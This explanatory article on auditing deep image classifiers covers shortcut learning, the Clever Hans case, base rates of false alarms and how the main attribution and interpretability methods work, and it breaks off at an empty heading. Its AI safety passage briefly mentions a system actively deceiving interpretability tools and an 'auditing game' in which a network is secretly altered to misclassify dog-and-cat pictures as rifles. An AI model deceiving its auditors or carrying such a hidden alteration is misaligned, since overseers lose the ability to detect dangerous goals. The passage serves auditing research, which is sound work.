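# Methods for auditing what deep supervised models have learned

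## What an audit of a trained classifier has to find out

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples that each pair an input, such as an X-ray image, with a label, such as "arthritis" or "no arthritis". A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Hospitals use classifiers to screen scans, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians. An audit tries to find out what a trained classifier relies on and where it fails. Audits are necessary because a classifier can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task, and this is often not apparent from its average test score.

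### How a classifier learns

Most image classifiers are deep neural networks. Such a network takes an image's brightness values as a long list of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 50 layers and about 25 million weights.

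Training sets these weights automatically. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and over many passes through the examples, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total loss. Using any property of the images that helps match the labels will lower the loss, whether or not that property has anything to do with knees or disease.

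*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes how developers usually divide their data. They fit the weights on the training set and use a smaller tuning set, which many researchers call the validation set, to choose settings such as the length of training. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it to estimate how well the network will do on new cases. A network that has only memorised its training images will do badly on the test set, so the test set is a good guard against that particular failure, known as overfitting.

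Engineers call a deep network opaque, or a black box, even though they can print out every weight. No single weight represents anything a radiologist would recognise, each output depends on millions of multiplications, and the rule the network follows is not written down anywhere. A doctor therefore cannot read through 25 million weights and object to one of them, as they could with an item on a ten-item checklist.

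### Why a high test score leaves the question open

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a trained ResNet-50 that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data but has no proper connection with the task. The network's learned reliance on the tag is a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues add that calling a feature spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. Statistics can show that tags and arthritis are correlated, but can't establish that the tag is irrelevant to the diagnosis while a narrowed joint is relevant.

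An invented example shows how the shortcut can survive testing. Suppose two hospitals supply 5,000 images each. The first is a specialist joint clinic that tags all its images, 80% of which come from patients with arthritis. The second uses no tag, and 10% of its images come from patients with arthritis. The rule "tag means arthritis, no tag means healthy" is right for 4,000 of the clinic's images and 4,500 of the other hospital's, or 85% overall. A test set chosen at random from the same 10,000 images has roughly the same mixture, so the rule scores about 85% on it too. At a third hospital that uses no tag and where 10% of patients have arthritis, the rule would be right 90% of the time but miss every case of arthritis, because it labels every untagged image healthy.

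In real data, where an image came from can be a good predictor of its label. Pneumonia was far more common in the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues had from one hospital system (34.2%) than in those from another (1.2%), and ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

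*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three get the same score on any test set that shares the arrangement, so separating them requires a test on pictures with a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference from the training data. For example, randomly varying the size of the shapes would make the pixel-counting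 rule fail.

Nothing in the training pictures favours shape as the rule, although most people would say it was the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". An audit therefore needs a person's view of what the classifier ought to be using, which the data cannot provide.

Developers who compare several candidate networks face the same difficulty earlier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation data often contain the training set's spurious correlations too, so scores stay high while developers are choosing which model to keep. Testing on data from an outside hospital helps, as the pneumonia figures show, but it can also fail. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of chest X-ray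 models, warns that the outside data may contain the same shortcuts, in which case a good external score does not rule out that the model relies on them.

### Clever Hans

Many researchers call this failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that drew crowds in Germany at the start of the twentieth century. Hans's owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. His answers were usually correct, like those of a classifier with a high test score, and he appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. A commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

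The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans*. He held up cards with numbers on them and asked Hans to tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew what was on the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see it. A horse that could read would have done well in both conditions. Pfungst then looked for the cue by blocking one sense at a time, starting with sight. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Watching the questioners closely, Pfungst saw that they were unknowingly giving Hans cues. They bent forward very slightly after asking, and he began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped.

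In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. Hans answered 72% of those doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse had seen nothing, which made sight seem not to matter. The test was so badly controlled that it nearly ruled out sight, even though the cue was visual.

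Geirhos and colleagues draw on the psychology of the time of Clever Hans, the horse, for the rule that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. Some researchers still name the problem after Clever Hans, while others call it shortcut learning, simplicity bias or spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender complain that these communities study the same problem but mostly cite their own work.

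### What an auditor can examine

How far an auditor can follow Pfungst's example depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the network's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and its gradients (how much an output would shift if some number changed slightly). Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper recommends that auditors disclose which kind they had, since nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing it.

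A model's behaviour on chosen inputs is the most direct evidence of a shortcut. To test the knee classifier, an auditor can paste the tag onto images that lack it and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues measure this effect with the spurious score. They start with untagged images that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag, add the tag, and record the share that the model then assigns to that class. A score near 1 means that adding the tag is nearly always enough to change the prediction. A score near 0 shows only that the model does not rely on this tag in this way.

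An auditor can examine a network's internals to study how it reaches its answer. This often produces a heat map, which colours each part of an image according to how much it supposedly contributed to the output. But a network can carry information without using it, and an auditor has to distinguish the two. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from the two main systems. The X-rays therefore contain enough information to identify the hospital system, but this result does not establish how much the pneumonia network used that information.

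An auditor who has the data and labels can count how often the tag and the label "arthritis" occur together without running the model. A strong association means the network could have learned to use the tag as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the network did. Checking the same records may also reveal wrong labels, which distort both the training and the model's score.

### Suspected and unsuspected flaws

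All of this is much easier for an auditor who already suspects the tag. The pasting test requires a tag to paste. Feature attribution, the family of methods behind heat maps, has a similar requirement. To confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class associated with it. The engineer in their example can do neither because she doesn't know which feature to suspect. If none of her images carry the tag, she can't see the feature that would reveal the shortcut. In their experiments with planted flaws, the explanation methods they tried could help confirm a visible feature that the user knew about in advance, but were ineffective when the user did not.

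Group labels, which record whether each image contains a given spurious feature, would help because they make it simple to compare the model's accuracy on tagged and untagged knees. Delzer and Bender note that these labels are rarely available in practice, and somebody has to suspect a feature before labelling images for it.

Pfungst had a short list of possibilities to check because a horse has few senses, though he allowed for an unknown one. The list of things that might predict a label in a set of images has no obvious end. It includes the scanner, the blur of the background and, as Geirhos and colleagues note, fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Even an image with no apparent connection to a label can help predict it. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models to "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans, and the models were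 surprisingly accurate.

Testing for more flaws also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an auditor tests a model for reliance on 20 spurious features, none of which it uses, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The auditor can lower this chance by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but will then miss more real flaws.

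### Detection rate and false alarm rate

An audit's detection rate is the share of flawed models that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Judging an audit requires both rates, because an audit that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, ran a dozen of them on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three raised an alarm every time.

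Even an audit with reasonably good detection and false alarm rates can be misleading when few models are flawed. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are flawed, and the audit has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound models | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 flagged models (31%) are flawed. Someone who discarded every flagged model would lose 18 good models along with the 8 flawed ones, and would still use the 2 flawed models that the audit missed. In general, if a share p of the models is flawed, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then the share of flagged models that are flawed is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If half of the models were flawed, about 80% of the same audit's flags would be correct. If one in ten were flawed but the false alarm rate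 were 5%, about 64% would be correct.

A flag is therefore a better reason to examine a model further than to reach a verdict on it. Running a second audit with the same error rates on the 26 flagged models would also raise the figure to 64%, if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. Two methods that compute nearly the same thing from the same gradients would not make independent mistakes.

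### The interest from AI safety

Auditing also matters to researchers who worry about much more capable systems. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity interpretability team, explained why in conversations that Evan Hubinger summarized in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). In a comment on the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The benefit he ranked first was a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. Developers examine what a system has learned before deploying it, and if they find a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard the system and train another. Hubinger adds that this requires a system that isn't actively deceiving the tools. Olah also wanted methods that catch problems reliably instead of by luck, and the Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for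 example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan doubted that the team's practice of inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale to powerful systems, and asked how often the auditors had won.

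## How the main interpretability methods work

Interpretability methods turn a trained network into something a person can inspect, such as a heat map, a list of concepts, a set of training examples or an altered image. They measure different things, so two correct calculations on the same prediction can give different numbers. A small invented model shows how. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier computes its pneumonia score as

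f = 2t + l + tl

where t is 1 if the image carries a hospital's tag and l is 1 if the lung shows a sign of disease. Otherwise they are 0. The last term adds an extra point when both are present. An image with both features scores 4, one with only the tag scores 2, one with only the lung sign scores 1, and one with neither scores 0. Feature attribution methods try to say how much of the 4 comes from the tag.

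### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If t and l can take values between 0 and 1, the gradient for the tag is 2 + l and the gradient for the lung sign is 1 + t. For the image with both features, they are 3 and 2. Because gradients are rates rather than shares of the score, they need not add up to the score of 4.

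Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to photographs. Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each weight. Running it back to the pixels gives the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single pass. They took the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels. The brightest pixels in the resulting map are those where a small change would alter the score most.

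Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add random noise to each, compute a gradient map M for every copy, and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps with noise of about 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the result is slightly less precise about the exact image than the plain gradient. In the invented model, SmoothGrad still gives 3 and 2 on average, because the noise cancels out.

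Versions of SmoothGrad differ in whether they keep the signs of the gradients they average, which matters when comparing results. The original formula keeps them, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines SmoothGrad with absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. When drawing the map, Smilkov and colleagues also capped the most extreme values at the 99th percentile, since a few very bright pixels can otherwise leave the rest almost black.

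### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which this hides a feature's effect. A score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 increased the score to 1.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of any feature, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that feature has travelled:

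IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat-score example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1.

For the X-ray model with baseline (0, 0), both features equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for the tag is 2 + α, which averages 2.5. The gradient for the lung sign is 1 + α, which averages 1.5. The two averages sum to 4, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a limited number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 points.

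The attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), an image that already has the tag, the tag gets an attribution of 0 and the lung sign gets 2. This is correct for that comparison, because the two images differ only in the lung sign. For the same reason, a black pixel gets no attribution when the baseline is a black image.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players in game theory. To apply them to a model, an auditor adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the X-ray model there are two orders. If the tag comes first, it adds 2 and the lung sign then adds 2. If the lung sign comes first, it adds 1 and the tag then adds 3. The tag's average is 2.5 and the lung sign's is 1.5.

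With M features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the X-ray model, but they can disagree on others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

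A network usually needs all its inputs, so leaving a feature out needs a definition. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, and call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values. Starting from the model's average output, these attributions add up to its output for the image. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the output, they are zero for missing features, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

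Computing the expected output also requires choosing whether to account for dependence between features. Suppose half of the training images have both the tag and the lung sign and the other half have neither, so the average score is 2. If the calculation accounts for dependence, knowing that either feature is present implies the other, and the expected score rises to 4. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole increase, so each gets 1 on average. Many programs instead fill in the unknown feature as if it were independent of the known one. The expected score is then 3 with only the tag known and 2.5 with only the lung sign known, and the attributions become 1.25 and 0.75. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions generally agree only if the features are independent, and want every study to state which it used.

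Computing exact Shapley values requires the score for every set of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features. Kernel SHAP instead samples some of the sets and fits a linear model to their scores. A set of s of the M features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the linear model has to match those two scores exactly. In the X-ray model with baseline (0, 0), this means the two attributions must add up to 4. Attributions of 2.5 and 1.5 then fit the remaining scores of 2 and 1 most closely, and these are again the Shapley values.

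In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove limits on what SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions can reveal. They describe both methods as depending on how a model behaves on a baseline distribution. This distribution is usually the training data for SHAP and a single input for Integrated Gradients.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion measures how far a network's score falls when part of an image is covered, so an auditor can use it without seeing inside the network. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Sliding a grey square across the image and recording the change at each position produces a heat map. In the X-ray model, removing the tag lowers the score by 3 and removing the lung sign lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 5 rather than 4 because each includes the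 extra point the model adds when both features are present.

LIME hides many parts of an image at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many versions of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output for each. Versions closer to the original get more weight, according to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then selects a small number of patches, ten in their image example, and fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using each patch's coefficient as its attribution.

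The weights affect LIME's coefficients. Suppose LIME uses all four versions of the X-ray image, giving a weight of 1 to the original, ½ to each version with one feature missing, and ¼ to the version with neither. The coefficients are then about 2.67 for the tag and 1.67 for the lung sign. Equal weights would give 2.5 and 1.5, and concentrating the weight more tightly around the original would move the coefficients towards 3 and 2.

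The choice of patches also limits what LIME can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so hiding patches can't explain the prediction.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer in *Grad-CAM* because its filters tend to respond to meaningful parts of objects and its feature maps still preserve where those parts are.

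To explain a class score, Grad-CAM computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the gradients over each map Aₖ gives that map a weight aₖ. The heat map is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ aₖAₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A place where their activations are 3 and 1 gets a value of 5, while a place where they are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to zero. A program then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map is only 14 by 14 cells, so it shows a region without fine detail. To add detail, they multiply it by a sharper pixel-level map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. The calculation is specific to a class, so a photograph with a dog and a cat can have a separate map for each.

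Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. At each layer, a neuron shares out its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

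where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and the sum in the denominator covers all the neurons feeding into j. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer under this basic rule, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output.

LRP scores can be positive or negative, so they can show that part of an image counted against a class. Delzer and Bender show heat maps for a network that learned to use the boldness of a watermark to tell smiling from non-smiling faces. In one photograph of a person who was not smiling, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling", while the bold watermark had negative relevance.

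### Concepts and internal features

A heat map can highlight a tag in the corner of an X-ray without showing whether the network responds to the tag's letters, brightness or position. Concept methods search a layer's activations for properties that people can name.

The most basic method is the linear probe. An auditor collects a layer's activations for images with and without a tag, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the probe does well on new images, the layer carries information about the tag that a weighted sum of its activations can extract. This does not show that the audited model uses the information, and the same limit applies to the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals.

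A concept activation vector takes the probe a step further. The probe's weights point in the direction in which activations change when the concept is present. For each image, the auditor computes how the class score would respond to a small step in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

where h is the layer's activations, ∇f(h) is the gradient of the class score with respect to them, and v is the concept vector. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, reports the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. If the score would rise for 80 out of 100 pneumonia images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV procedure repeats the calculation with vectors learned from random sets of images, to check that the concept's score is distinguishable from chance.

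To find the vector, Delzer and Bender recommend using images with and without the suspected spurious feature from the same class, because otherwise the vector may reflect differences between classes. They also prefer a newer version of the method that computes the vector from the covariance between the activations and the concept labels, because this is less sensitive to noise than using a probe's weights.

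Some methods search for concepts without labels, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) reviews several. One, ACE, cuts images into segments of different sizes, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. A person then decides what concept the segments in each group share, such as car tyres or headlights. ICE and CRAFT replace the grouping with a factorisation that expresses activations as sums of recurring parts.

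Network dissection is a method for naming individual units, such as the filters in a convolutional layer. It uses a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, material or colour. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) reports that the collection has 63,305 images. A program runs the images through the network, finds the places where a unit is most active, and measures their overlap with the marked regions for each concept. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The unit takes the name of the concept with the largest overlap, if that overlap exceeds a set threshold.

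Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by looking for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score and the second term discourages extreme pixel values. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels repeatedly in the direction that raised the score, leaving the network's weights alone. The same procedure works for a single neuron. The result is a synthetic picture of what the network responds to, and does not explain any particular prediction.

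Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by learning a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder turns a layer's activations h into feature values a, and a decoder tries to reconstruct h from them. A common version trains both to minimise

‖h − decoded(a)‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature values to zero.

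Researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to language models, though Kumar and Ahuja also cite recent work on vision models. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used one with 32,768 features on a layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They write that researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and having a person or another model identify what those inputs share. To test a feature's effect, they set its value to zero, ran the rest of the model on the reconstructed activations, and measured how the output changed.

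### Training examples

Other methods trace a prediction back to the training data. The ideal test would be to remove one example, retrain the network from scratch and see what changed, but repeating this for a million examples would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep networks in 2017.

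The estimate combines two gradients of the loss with respect to the weights: one for the training example z and one for the test image. It also needs the Hessian H, which describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the loss on the test image by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive number means that removing the example would increase the loss, so the example helped the prediction. A large negative number means the example hurt the prediction, perhaps because its label is wrong.

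Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that number for every case. Training it on the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 with a squared-error loss sets the weight to their average, 2. The influence formula predicts that removing the 5 would lower the weight by 0.75. The real drop is 1, and the prediction is too small because the formula extrapolates from a very small change in how much the example counts in training. For a network with 25 million weights, H would have about 625 trillion entries, so programs approximate its effect without writing out the full matrix.

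Later methods of training-data attribution avoid the Hessian or approximate it differently. TracIn (2020) uses copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, it multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the test image and weights the result by the size of the training steps, then adds up the results across copies. A large positive total means that learning from the example also reduced the loss on the test image. Datamodels (2022) takes a more direct approach, in which researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts a network's output based on which examples were in its training set. TRAK (2023) needs less computation because it compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and averages over a few trained networks.

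An auditor who traced the X-ray model's error on a tagged image of a healthy patient might find that the most influential training images were tagged images of sick patients. Someone would still have to look through those images and notice the tag, because the influence ranking alone wouldn't identify it as the reason.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that gets a different prediction. A typical program searches for an input x′ that minimises

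distance(x, x′) + λ × loss(f(x′), desired class)

so that the result stays close to the original while moving into the desired class.

Suppose the X-ray model reports pneumonia when its score is above 1.5, and the program can remove either the lung sign or the tag from the image that has both. Removing the lung sign leaves a score of 2, so the model still reports pneumonia. Removing the tag leaves a score of 1, so it no longer does. The counterfactual is therefore the same X-ray without its tag.

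For real images, searching over individual pixels tends to produce adversarial perturbations, which change the model's output without visibly changing the image. Programs therefore often use an image generator to keep the altered image x′ realistic. The auditor compares x′ with the original and judges whether the difference should matter to the diagnosis.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Methods that explain one image at a time make it hard to find a shortcut that affects only some images, because nobody can look carefully at thousands of heat maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heat maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues apply it to images of one class at a time.

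The program begins by computing an LRP heat map for every image and shrinking the maps to the same small size. It then builds a network of similarities, in which each heat map is linked to its nearest neighbours. Delzer and Bender set the strength of the link between heat maps hᵢ and hⱼ to

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

so that identical maps have a link of 1 and very different ones have almost none.

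The next step, spectral clustering, looks for groups of heat maps with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The program puts the strengths of all the links into a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the total strength of each heat map's links. Each well-separated group adds one eigenvalue of L close to zero, so counting the eigenvalues before the jump to larger values gives the number of groups. If 70 heat maps highlight the lungs and 30 highlight the tag, there should be two eigenvalues near zero. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each heat map a short list of coordinates, which a standard clustering program uses to assign it to a group.

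Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that is not a deep network. Its heat maps for horses fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, a photographer's source tag in upright pictures, and the same tag in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. The other classifier, a deep network, had a different flaw. Some of its aeroplane predictions relied on the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps by hand.

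SpRAy can also use relevance scores from deeper layers. Delzer and Bender explain that this helps when two features occupy the same pixels, such as the texture and colour of a background, because a deeper layer may represent them in separate channels. Once a person has recognised what the images in a cluster have in common, they can assign group labels to all of them at once.

### What each method requires

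The last column of the table lists what the auditor must suspect or choose in advance. Methods that explain a single prediction also need an image in which the feature affects the output.

| Method | Access needed | Output | What the auditor must already suspect or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | White-box | Heat map of the score's sensitivity to each pixel | No particular feature |
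| Integrated Gradients | White-box | Each pixel's share of the difference from a baseline | No particular feature, but a baseline that lacks it |
| Kernel SHAP | Black-box, plus background data | Each part's share of the difference from the average output | No particular feature, but parts that could separate it from the rest |
| Occlusion, LIME | Black-box | Score change or linear coefficient for each patch | No particular feature, but patches that could isolate it |
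| Grad-CAM | White-box | Coarse heat map for one class | The class to explain |
| LRP | White-box | Signed heat map that adds up to the score | The class to explain |
| Linear probe | White-box, plus labelled examples | Accuracy with which a layer's activations predict a concept | The concept |
| TCAV | White-box, plus labelled examples | Share of images whose score would rise with the concept | The concept |
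| Network dissection | White-box, plus images with marked regions | Names for individual units | Concepts to include in the marked images |
| Feature visualisation | White-box | Synthetic image | The class or neuron to visualise |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box, plus many inputs | Large set of features for a person or model to name | No particular feature |
| Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK | White-box, plus training data | Training examples ranked by their effect on a prediction | A prediction worth tracing |
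| Datamodels | Training data and the means to retrain many times | Estimated effect of including each training example | A prediction worth tracing |
| Counterfactual explanation | Black-box or white-box, often with an image generator | Altered image with a different prediction | No particular feature |
| SpRAy | White-box, plus many images | Groups of similar heat maps | No particular feature, but the class to examine |

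## What mathematics proves about feature attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions, even when computed exactly, don't in general show whether altering a feature would alter the prediction. A large attribution on a hospital's tag doesn't establish that altering the tag would alter the prediction, and an attribution of zero doesn't establish that it wouldn't. Auditors will probably draw these conclusions, but they need to know more about the model to justify them.

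### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, as they do in Integrated Gradients. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, their average output is used. A method is linear if it handles separate parts of a model separately. When a score is a sum of functions that each use one feature, such as 2t + l, a linear method must give t the same attribution as it would for the model 2t alone.

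SHAP is complete and linear, and Integrated Gradients is too if the model is smooth enough. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete.

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average baseline output. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline in which half the examples have x = −0.8 and half have x = 0.8. The output at 1 is 0. The baseline outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. Someone who saw the negative attribution and lowered x slightly to raise the output would lower it instead.

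The calculation is correct. The output at 1 is 0.64 below the baseline average, but that is no guide to how the output changes when x moves a little. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to summary statistics such as averages. An explanation condenses a complicated function into a few numbers, and researchers have to establish separately whether those numbers are useful for a given task.

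### The audit as a hypothesis test

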